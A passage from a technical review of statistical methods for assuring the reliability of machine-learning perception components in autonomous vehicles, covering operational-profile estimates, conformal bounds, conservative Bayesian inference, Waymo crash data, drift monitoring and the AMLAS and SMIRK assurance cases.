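Finally, they added the products and combined the uncertainties. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is:

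Var(*p*) = Σ [*e*ᵢ² · Var(*u*ᵢ) + *u*ᵢ² · Var(*e*ᵢ) + Var(*u*ᵢ) · Var(*e*ᵢ)]

An upper bound with 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

Suppose the pedestrian detector had only three cells, and testers drew 1,000 samples from each. Real cells would be much smaller than these.

| Cell | Share of use (standard error) | Errors in 1,000 samples | Contribution to *p* | Contribution to the variance |
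|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.70 (0.03) | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0000005 |
| Street lamps | 0.25 (0.03) | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0000007 |
| Unlit road | 0.05 (0.01) | 200 | 0.0100 | 0.0000044 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 | 0.0000056 |

The square root of the total variance is 0.0024, so the upper bound is 0.0132 + 1.96 × 0.0024, or about 0.018. About 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often the vehicle uses unlit roads. Even unlimited sampling inside the cells would reduce the bound only to 0.017, so the team should collect more data on where the vehicle drives.

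### Results on points, images and vehicles

In the traffic light example, the method gave a failure probability of 0.0049, compared with a plain average of 0.0030 over all cells. The weighted figure is higher because the model makes most of its errors near the boundary between red and green, where inputs are also most common.

But the error rate on test data was 0.018, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's robustness. This explanation is incomplete because the method assumes the data come from the operational profile, in which case the test error estimates the same probability.

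Empty cells could explain much of the difference. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, its own vote gives the cell the wrong label, and the cell's error rate is recorded as zero. Results on two other sets of points fit this explanation. The estimate was 0.0083 against a test error of 0.080 with sparse data, which leave more cells empty, and 0.0052 against 0.0079 with dense data.

The published upper bound for the traffic light example, 0.004899, also looks too low. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the reported variance of 0.000004, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. If 0.000004 is the variance, the bound should be about 0.0088, which is still only half the test error.

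The space of possible images has far too many cells to check them all. Splitting the brightness range of each of the 784 pixels in a small digit image into two levels would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells. So Dong and colleagues used a neural network to compress each image into 8 numbers for digits or 16 for photographs, and estimated the operational profile in this smaller space. They then converted points from this space back into images, sampled regions around those images and averaged the error rates, weighting each region by its estimated density.

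| Model | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.315 |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.097 |

The estimate is a fiftieth of the test error for the first model and nearly four times the test error for the third. For photographs, the two measures also rank the models differently. Adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two-thirds. The estimate is a better guide than test error only if images in use vary the way the random pixel changes do.

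Weighting images by density also counts frequency twice if the dataset comes from real use, because common inputs already appear in it more often. Suppose 90% of inputs fall in one region with a 1% error rate, and 10% in another of equal size with a 20% error rate. The true failure probability is 2.9%, but counting frequency twice gives 1.2%. Double counting may partly explain the very low estimates for digits, where the weights were especially uneven.

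Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two vehicles. In a simulated water tank, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage. Adversarial training lowered the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85, but it improved the reliability estimate. On a real ground vehicle that recognised five traffic signs, adversarial training lowered the precision from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. It may also have reduced reliability there, according to the estimate.

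These studies show how to apply the method to a vehicle's detector but do not compare its estimates with failure rates observed in later use. The closest check involved a decision tree that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The method's results agreed with those from plain sampling of 100,000 inputs. This agreement supports the sampling procedure, but not the assumption that the samples resemble future patients.

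Training for the worst case is known to reduce precision, as it did for the ground vehicle. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training models to handle most disturbances instead of all, and reports that this reduces the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### Which assumptions are unsafe

The method assumes that the dataset represents real use. Balanced datasets do not, and they make the system look more reliable than it is whenever difficult conditions are rarer in the data than in use. Dong and colleagues say that a team can reweight the data using expert knowledge or records from similar products, then update the profile of expected use during operation. Estimating this profile does not require labels, so the additional data are relatively cheap.

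They also assume that each cell has one true label. The smallest distance between differently labelled points in a dataset can only shrink as more data arrive, so early estimates tend to make the cells too large. For the pedestrian detector, an image of a person in dark clothing on an unlit road may differ from an image of the empty road by less than 0.1 in every pixel, so both could fall in the same cell. If the cell's label is "no pedestrian", the method counts a missed person as a correct answer. Dong and colleagues recommend monitoring the smallest distance and redrawing the cells when it changes. Their rule for cells with conflicting labels is cautious, but it applies only after someone has recorded the conflict.

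The clearest bias towards optimism comes from letting the model label empty cells. With two classes, the most common answer accounts for at least half the samples, so the estimated error rate for an empty cell can't exceed 50%, even if the model is always wrong there. Dong and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption when the model performs very badly in some regions. They suggest finding those regions by other means or paying people to label more cells.

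Within a cell, the method treats all inputs as equally likely. Dong and colleagues think this is reasonable for small cells whose inputs differ only by noise, but they want a safety case to justify it. Changes in lighting, for example, affect neighbouring pixels together, which can make some inputs in a cell more likely than others. The resulting estimate could be too high or too low. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution of disturbances is unknown.

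The independence assumption mainly affects the upper bound. In the traffic light example, each bump in the density estimate is about 50 cells wide, so neighbouring estimates are correlated. If 100 equally weighted cells have fully correlated errors, the standard error of their total is ten times what the formula for independent errors gives, and the bound is too low. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify, but say that other reliability models also assume it to keep the mathematics manageable.

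For images, the formula also leaves out the uncertainty in each cell's error rate and share of use. Dong and colleagues consider this uncertainty negligible if both estimators are good and the team samples only a small part of the available regions. But in the three-cell example, uncertainty about share of use was the largest part of the variance.

They doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning is equally rigorous with weaker assumptions. Testing on independent inputs from the operational profile does need fewer assumptions, since it requires no cells, density estimate or votes. However, it takes many labelled inputs to support a low bound on the failure probability. The cell method is more useful for finding common situations in which small changes cause errors. A team should not use it to claim a lower failure probability than its test data support.

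### Conformal bounds

Several recent methods use conformal prediction to avoid estimating the distribution of inputs. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets out the basic result. Suppose a team has *N* past scores, such as how close each flight came to a safety limit. Suppose also that the next score is exchangeable with them, meaning that every order of the *N* + 1 scores is equally likely. The chance that the next score is no higher than the *k*-th smallest past score is then at least *k*/(*N* + 1). The team can use this to set an alarm with a chosen miss rate. For Pai's target of 0.0002, it would need at least 4,999 past scores.

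*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies the result to complete runs of a control system. If *k* of *N* runs fail, it sets the error level for the next run at (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1). A run counts as a failure if the system enters an unsafe state at any point, so successive moments within a run don't have to be independent.

After 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, this formula gives 1/15,001, or about 0.00007. That is a third of the exact 95% bound of 0.0002, because the conformal guarantee holds on average over all the test sets the team might have drawn. A component that misses 0.0001 of signs can still complete 15,000 approaches without a miss, and then 0.00007 is too low. For 95% confidence about its own component, the team needs the bound of 0.0002.

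The guarantee is also an average over inputs. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes classifiers that output a set of possible labels that includes the true one with a chosen probability. As with an overall error rate, results at night can be much worse than the average. If the vehicle moves to a night route, the inputs are no longer exchangeable with the earlier data, and the guarantee no longer holds.

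Conformal methods can handle larger networks than formal proof can, so two tools in the verification competition included them. Ladner and colleagues note that these methods provide only probabilistic guarantees. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise proposes robustness certificates that require less computation and whose guarantees hold on average.

### Artificial and natural changes

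A robustness result is relevant to safety only if the changes it covers resemble those the component will meet. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested this for models that label every pixel of a street scene. It compared the models' scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in adverse conditions such as fog, snow and darkness. The two sets of scores had a very strong positive correlation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same finding and concludes that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions.

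That conclusion is reasonable for choosing between models, but not for estimating a failure rate. If three models have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% under artificial fog and 30%, 40% and 50% in real fog, the correlation is perfect, yet every artificial result is 20 percentage points too low. The team still needs real images to measure the difference. The finding is also about visible corruptions, so it does not show that tiny independent pixel changes predict failures in fog.

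Formal tools can cover more natural changes if engineers describe them mathematically. One set of cases in the competition involved small movements of an indoor camera. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, a neural network generated slanted versions of handwritten digits, and several tools settled all 72 cases. Those proofs cover every slanted digit the generator can produce within the stated limits, but real handwriting may vary in ways the generator does not reproduce.

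## Combining development evidence with operating experience

Tests and robustness checks cover conditions that the team selected or simulated. Real use exposes the component to the actual mix of traffic and weather, and every hour without a failure adds to the evidence. But these hours accumulate slowly compared with the number needed to demonstrate the low failure rates required in safety analyses, so developers try to add what they know from development.

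### What a failure-free record can show

Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how likely it is to keep going. They assumed a constant failure rate and an assessor who knows nothing else about the program. If the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after *t*₀ hours without a failure:

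P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program has a 99% chance of running without failure for the next 10 hours, a 50% chance for the next 1,000 hours, and a 1% chance for the next 100,000 hours.

Civil aviation allows one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Under the formula, a system would have to run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of testing without failure to have even odds of surviving the next billion. The aviation limit is not excessive, because even at that rate, according to an estimate cited by Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

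An assessor with a strong prior belief can get around the formula, but only by assuming most of the conclusion. Suppose the assessor wants to conclude that a system has even odds of surviving a million hours, and can test it for 1,000. In the simplest version of the model, the assessor must believe before the test that the system has even odds of surviving 999,000 hours.

Butler and Finelli found the same limit at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991; journal version 1993). They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel until one failed would take an average of 114 years. One failure is too little evidence to distinguish this system reliably from one ten times worse, and waiting for three failures would take 342 years.

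Finding and fixing faults does not sufficiently shorten the time needed to demonstrate high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system for which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's analysis.

Redundancy fails for a different reason, which is that testing can easily miss failures the redundant parts share. Butler and Finelli imagine three separately written versions of a program, each failing once in 100,000 hours, with a vote to settle disagreements. If the versions fail independently, at least two will fail together about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and the system would fail more than 300 times as often as its developers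 claimed. The freight train's six obstacle detection channels could also share failures that testing misses.

Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt became whether the simulator and the software that checks the results were correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor could fail on at most one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for the earlier Sizewell B reactor.

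They also explained that the lowest failure probability anyone can credibly claim depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. A common misreading had credited them with a fixed limit, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They would say more about confidence if they rewrote the paper. They see good development practice as evidence that software may contain no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. The pedestrian detector's developers cannot use that argument, because they know that the detector makes mistakes.

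### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior belief is more useful when the target is modest. The software in Sizewell B's primary protection system was originally required to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence from development, testing and analysis supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup, and the regulators accepted that figure. Some of the reasoning was roughly that, because people were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as true.

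In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues asked when such reasoning is valid. A full Bayesian calculation needs the expert's belief about every possible failure probability, which few experts can supply. The paper's approach, known as conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001". It then distributes the expert's belief over the possible failure probabilities in the least favourable way that fits the statement.

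Suppose the delivery vehicle's team makes that statement about its detector and wants 99% belief that the detector misses at most one crossing pedestrian in 1,000. The worst case places the 90% belief on a miss probability of exactly 0.0001, because any lower value would make successes more likely. It places the other 10% just above 0.001, because a much higher probability would soon cause a miss and so be easier to rule out.

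After *n* encounters without a miss, Bayes' theorem gives the remaining doubt:

doubt = 0.1 × 0.999^*n* / (0.1 × 0.999^*n* + 0.9 × 0.9999^*n*)

The doubt falls to 1% at *n* = 2,663. The classical failure-free rule, which uses no prior belief, requires 4,603 encounters for 99% confidence. The saving depends heavily on the 90%:

| Prior belief that the miss probability is at most 0.0001 | Encounters without a miss for 99% belief in 0.001 |
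|---|---|
| 50% | 5,103 |
| 70% | 4,162 |
| 80% | 3,564 |
| 90% | 2,663 |
| 95% | 1,834 |
| 99% | 0 |

When the team's prior confidence is below about 61%, the method requires more encounters than the classical rule. This can happen because classical confidence describes how often a test procedure errs, while the table is based on belief about one detector, with the remaining doubt distributed in the worst possible way. The strength of the prior claim also matters. If the team can claim only 0.0005 with 90% confidence, it needs 4,793 encounters, which is no fewer than the classical rule requires.

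Bishop and colleagues calculate a different quantity, the chance that the system fails on the next demand. With the same 90% belief, this chance could be as high as 10% before testing, but after only 44 encounters without a miss it is below 1 in 1,000 even in the worst case. This number is an average over the detector's possible miss rates. When an assessor uses it in a calculation for the whole vehicle, there may still be nearly a 10% chance that this detector misses more than one pedestrian in 1,000. They also warn that the worst case for one question is generally not the worst case for another, so the team has to choose its question first.

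If the expert says nothing about failure probabilities below 0.0001, the method also can't justify a claim that low, no matter how much successful operation follows. An expert who gives some credence to the system being perfect can justify a lower claim, but the detector's developers can't.

### What could justify the 90%

One possible basis is the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini treat each use of a development method as a trial that either meets the requirement or does not. If the method has succeeded in all *n* trials, and the assessor started with no opinion, the chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

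But the team has to know that the eight earlier detectors each missed at most one pedestrian in 10,000. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 46,050 encounters without a miss for each detector, or 368,400 altogether, to save 1,940 encounters on the ninth. This makes sense only if the earlier detectors have already collected the data in service.

Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, modelled the value of such records in more detail. They considered three earlier products that had each completed ten million demands without a failure. Under most of the starting assumptions they tried, a fourth product then had about a 75% chance of completing ten million demands without a failure. If the fourth product had already done so, its chance of completing another ten million was above 90% based on its own record alone. Adding more demands to the three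 earlier records would not help much, because the main uncertainty is how much products in the family differ, and three products provide little evidence of that.

The model also requires the products to be similar, meaning that an assessor would have no prior reason to expect one to be more reliable than another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no accepted measure of similarity. A detector built for a new camera and trained on data from a new city may not belong to the same family as its predecessors.

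Compliance with a process standard is an even weaker basis, because historical records contain little evidence of the failure rates that each level achieves. The team's best source is probably an earlier round of tests on the same detector, but it cannot then count those encounters again towards the 2,663. For a company's first detector, 90% belief in 0.0001 would be hard to defend, and a more realistic 50% would save no testing.

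### Shadow operation

The team can collect the remaining encounters through shadow operation, without putting anyone at risk from the detector. In shadow operation, a component runs in a real vehicle on live sensor data, but a human driver or an older system stays in control and the component's outputs do not affect the vehicle. At five crossing pedestrians an hour, one van would record 2,663 encounters in about 530 hours.

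These encounters come from real streets, but they differ from those the detector would face if it were controlling the car. A careful driver slows down early near a school, so the detector has the children in view from closer and for longer than it might otherwise. The team also has to find out what was really there. If it checks only the occasions when the driver braked and the detector reported nothing, it will overlook pedestrians whom both missed.

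### A separate belief for each situation

The calculations so far assume a single failure probability for all encounters. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object that a camera is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. Their method, intended for data from shadow operation and similar sources, divides the operational design domain into situations. Combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night gives eight situations. The method estimates the failure probability separately for each situation and assumes that it is roughly constant within that situation.

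The estimates use subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that records how much evidence lies behind a number. An "opinion" about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. It also has a base rate, *a*, which is the probability to use in the absence of evidence. After *r* successes and *s* failures:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
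- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- expected probability of success = belief + *a* × uncertainty

With five successes, 17 failures and a base rate of 0.5, belief is 0.208, disbelief 0.708 and uncertainty 0.083. The expected probability of success is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25. With no data, uncertainty is 1.

Each new observation updates the opinion for the situation in which it occurred. If the vehicle's sensors indicate an 80% chance that it was raining and a 20% chance that it was dry, a miss counts as 0.8 failures in rain and 0.2 in dry conditions. The method combines these opinions into an overall figure by weighting each one by how often its situation occurs, and the result includes the uncertainty about those frequencies.

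Herd and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 simulated observations spread over eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true values and stayed less certain for rare situations. The simulation kept the failure rate constant in each situation, as the calculation assumes, so this result confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

They then trained an object detector on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled images from American roads, and tested it on the validation images. Every labelled person counted as one trial.

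| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog. With only 22 people in that row, an exact 95% interval for recall runs from about 8% to 45%. The detector is probably much worse in fog, but the team cannot tell by how much. Herd and colleagues suggest keeping the vehicle off the road in such conditions or collecting more data first.

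Combining the results for each situation gave the same overall recall as pooling, 0.653, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The two recalls match because both calculations use the dataset's mix of situations. If fog at dawn or dusk made up 5% of use instead of 0.1%, the weighted recall would fall to about 0.633, but the pooled recall would not change.

A 21-fold increase in this kind of uncertainty makes the confidence interval only about 4.6 times as wide, because the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, whereas the interval shrinks with its square root. Much of the increase comes from the formulas. Every situation starts with its own two units of uncertainty, so averaging over 20 situations gives roughly 20 times the uncertainty of one pool, even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. Herd and colleagues consider the pooled estimate overconfident.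 It is overconfident for a vehicle whose mix of conditions may change, but if the trials are independent, ordinary sampling theory supports the narrower interval for the mix in the dataset.

The sensitivity tests covered the base rate, mistakes about the situation, and scarce data. Raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the expected recall in clear daytime only from 0.6499 to 0.6503, but in fog it increased from 0.217 to 0.283. The dataset had only one example of a truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. For that case, the method gave an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. The 0.33 mostly reflects the base rate, so it is misleading without the uncertainty.

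The paper simulates mistakes about the situation by moving up to half of the clear-daytime results into harder situations. It concludes that this gradually turns the method back into a pooled estimate and does not create false precision. But its formulas suggest a bigger problem for rare situations. If 1% of the clear-daytime results are mislabeled as fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall there rises from 0.25 to about 0.51 and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so a small fault in the weather labels could hide the detector's worst weakness.

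Dividing the domain also means the team needs more data. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected miss probability in a situation falls to 0.001 only after 998 encounters without a miss. Eight situations need nearly 8,000 such encounters, and a realistic domain has far more than eight situations. Herd and colleagues propose grouping situations in a hierarchy to limit this growth. They acknowledge that the method, like coverage measures, cannot account for situations nobody has listed.

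### Driverless mileage

Road vehicles offer the largest public record of learned components in operation. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, about one per 100 million miles. This calculation again uses the failure-free rule, so it assumes no deaths over that distance. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to a RAND statistician quoted by Fortune (2016). The underlying report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, estimated that answering other questions about deaths and injuries could take up to hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before release.

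One company has now almost reached the 275 million. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its September update, published by Waymo (2026), covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its crash rates compare as follows with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
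|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row implies about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for sampling error in such a small count, the 95% upper bound on the service's crash rate is about 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. This is strong evidence that the service is involved in fewer serious crashes than average drivers would be on the same streets.

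It does not answer RAND's original question, because the row combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over this distance, too few for a precise comparison. Results for single cities are also weaker evidence. Atlanta shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two in Waymo's 8.6 million miles there. A service with the same serious-crash rate as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none over that distance.

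The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo uses police records from the same counties, adjusts them for where its cars drive in each city, and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. It could not adjust for the time of day. The cities have little snow, and the benchmark excludes motorways. Waymo also could not use the stricter benchmark of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The crash reports are mandatory and public, so other researchers can check the counts.

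The delivery vehicle's team can infer little about its own detector from these results, because they describe complete vehicles, in which other sensors and cautious driving can compensate for a miss. The mileage is also far too small to show that a failure rate meets the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 14 million hours. Even if a type of failure had never occurred in that time, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 200 times the limit.

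Waymo uses a safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether each new software release is safe enough. It later uses the crash record to check whether its approval process works.

### Retraining

A record of miles or encounters applies only to the version that produced it, because retraining can introduce new misses along with improvements. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only direct way to regain confidence after repairing ordinary software is to run the new version for a long time.

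Engineers often argue that a small change to a proven design carries little risk. Littlewood and Strigini accept this argument when the parts interact in such simple, well-understood ways that testing the new part is enough. Even mechanical engineers can strengthen one part of a structure and unexpectedly shift the load to another. Retraining does not fit this condition well, because it can change the response to any input. The argument is still useful for the rest of the learned component. If the tracking code and the emergency brake have not changed, evidence about them remains valid for the inputs it covered.

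The record of earlier versions can also support a prior belief about the new one, as in Littlewood and Wright's model. If three good earlier versions justified 75% belief in a miss probability of 0.0001, conservative Bayesian inference would require 3,883 new encounters instead of 4,603. The number of versions matters more here than total mileage, so a company with 100 million miles on one version has less support for the next than one might expect from the mileage.

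A direct comparison of versions can carry over more. The new version can fail only where the old one also fails or where the old one succeeds, so:

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(new fails where old succeeds)

Suppose the old detector completed 10,000 independent encounters without a miss, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0003 on its miss probability. The team then runs both versions on 30,000 other recorded encounters and finds none in which the new version misses someone the old one detected. This gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0001 on the probability of such a miss. The new version's miss probability is therefore at most 0.0004, with at least 90% confidence. People need to examine only the encounters on which the versions disagree, which makes a large comparison practical.

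The recordings must meet the usual conditions for test data. Replaying them cannot show how the vehicle's behaviour would change with the new version in control, but the team can reduce this gap by running the new version in shadow operation alongside the old one before switching over.

### Detecting drift

The operating record can also lose its value if conditions change while the model stays the same. The company may take on evening deliveries, or a new housing estate may bring more children onto the route. The company can monitor for such drift by tracking the conditions around the vehicle, the mix of inputs, or the failures.

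*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a way to monitor the operating conditions of a car that parks itself. The method works backwards from hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian, to measurable conditions, such as fog, light and speed, and sets a permitted range for each. While the car is moving, its sensor readings enter a Bayesian network, which models how the conditions and the quality of the development evidence affect one another. The network recalculates the confidence in the object detector, and the monitor can signal when the car leaves its operational design domain. The monitor can react within a single journey, but only to conditions that engineers have listed and the car can measure.

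Slower changes show up in the mix of inputs. Suppose the delivery team assumed that 5% of encounters happen at night when it estimated the failure probability. It would then expect about 20 of the latest 400 encounters to be at night. If it counts 36, the profile has probably changed, because the chance of seeing so many under the old mix is less than one in 1,000. The team can then reweight its results as it did for the test set. This check doesn't require labelling any pedestrians. If the team repeats it daily on new data with a threshold of one in 1,000, it will still raise a false alarm about once every three years.

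A change in the miss rate itself takes much longer to detect. If the rate doubled from 0.001 to 0.002, the team would have to check about 9,000 encounters for an 80% chance of noticing, at the usual 5% false alarm rate. One van would take about 1,800 hours to collect them. Disagreements between the camera and a radar can give an earlier warning, if the radar does not miss the same people.

Drift also makes it unclear how long old evidence should count. CUBICS gives every past observation the same weight, and Herd and colleagues warn that the resulting confidence may no longer match current performance. They leave gradual discounting to future work. Discounting would also limit how much evidence can accumulate. If the team records 10,000 encounters a year and halves the weight of each one every year, the total weight never exceeds about 14,400 encounters. If we treat that total as an ordinary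 sample size, the 95% bound on the miss probability can never fall below about 0.0002, however many years the vehicle runs without missing anyone.

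## Building the assurance case and judging confidence in it

Test results, data checks and operating records support a decision to use a system only when someone connects them to a claim about it. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, makes these connections in six stages. Each stage has an argument pattern, a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. The claim in the first pattern is that a component "satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The developer fills in the component's name and attaches documents describing the system, environment and requirements. The patterns are diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that break each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly. Side notes record the context, assumptions and justifications.

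### The six stages of AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a detector that finds stop signs in camera images.

| Stage | Claim | Main documents | Numbers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the requirements that the system's safety analysis gives it | Descriptions of the system, component and environment; the component's safety requirements | Detect a sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it; report a false sign in fewer than 1% of images; place signs within 1.2 metres |
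| 2. Requirements | The model's requirements capture the intent of the component's requirements | Model requirements; results of expert review or simulation | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; collection log; validation results | Equal numbers of each road sign; images of every viable combination of conditions |
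| 4. Learning | The team developed the model appropriately, and it passes internal tests | Development log; internal test results | Missed and false detections for each candidate model |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data its developers have not used | Justification of the verification data; test and proof results | Precision score on new images; thickest fog at which it stays above 0.90 |
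| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model is in the vehicle | Log of deployment assumptions; hardware check; integration test results | The same measurements, repeated on the vehicle's computer |

The numbers in stage 1 should come from the system hazard. Paterson and colleagues list what the calculation needs: how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, how many signs the vehicle will pass, how many images it gets of each, and how many detections it needs in order to stop. They do not show the calculation. An assessor would ask for it because, for example, a 1% limit on false signs would allow about six false stop signs a minute at ten images a second, and the vehicle would be safe only if later processing removed nearly all of them.

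A detector can pass stage 2 without limiting the hazard as stage 1 requires. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 90% of images and never reports a false one. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes stage 2, but it misses 10% of the signs, twice what stage 1 allows. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that their chosen score satisfies the stage 1 requirements, and an average precision of 0.90 is not enough to show that.

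The tool described for stage 5 tests the detector under increasingly thick simulated fog. In an illustrative plot, the score drops below 0.90 when the fog level exceeds 0.5. The detector is robust enough if real fog stays below that level, so the team must also convert 0.5 into metres of visibility. In stage 6, the team repeats the tests on the vehicle's computer because it may store the model's weights less precisely than the development computer.

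*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* takes acceptable risk targets as an input rather than determining them, and its first pattern assumes that the system's safety analysis set the component's requirements correctly. A developer can therefore fill in every blank in the patterns and still have the wrong target.

Paterson and colleagues cite applications in several fields. One team used AMLAS for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The hardest part was defining unsafe treatment and how the model's output could contribute to it, which required clinicians, developers and safety engineers to work together. Another team built a complete argument for a wildfire alert system around two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. In a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, a new hazard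 emerged only in deployment. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

These applications show that people can use AMLAS in different fields, but they don't show that systems with an AMLAS case fail less often. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method through case studies. They list two open questions: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, and how to justify the desired data properties on safety grounds.

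### SMIRK, a complete published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full AMLAS case, published with its code, data and test reports. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking function that runs only in a simulator. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects objects that do not resemble the training data, and a set of rules screens out impossible cases such as flying pedestrians. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

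The operational design domain is deliberately simple, covering a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and speeds up to 70 km/h. Workshop participants identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images.

| Requirement | Limit | Neural network alone | With anomaly detector |
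|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as specified, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets all its requirements, but the fourth row contradicts this. The specification allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss. The results use a limit of 3%, so 2.3% passes there but fails the specified requirement.

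This requirement matters because it is the only one that limits runs of misses. As with Pai's sign detector, a low miss rate per image offers little protection if the misses cluster, and SMIRK's do. With the anomaly detector on, the testers found 3,499 sequences with two or more misses, compared with about 560 expected if misses were independent.

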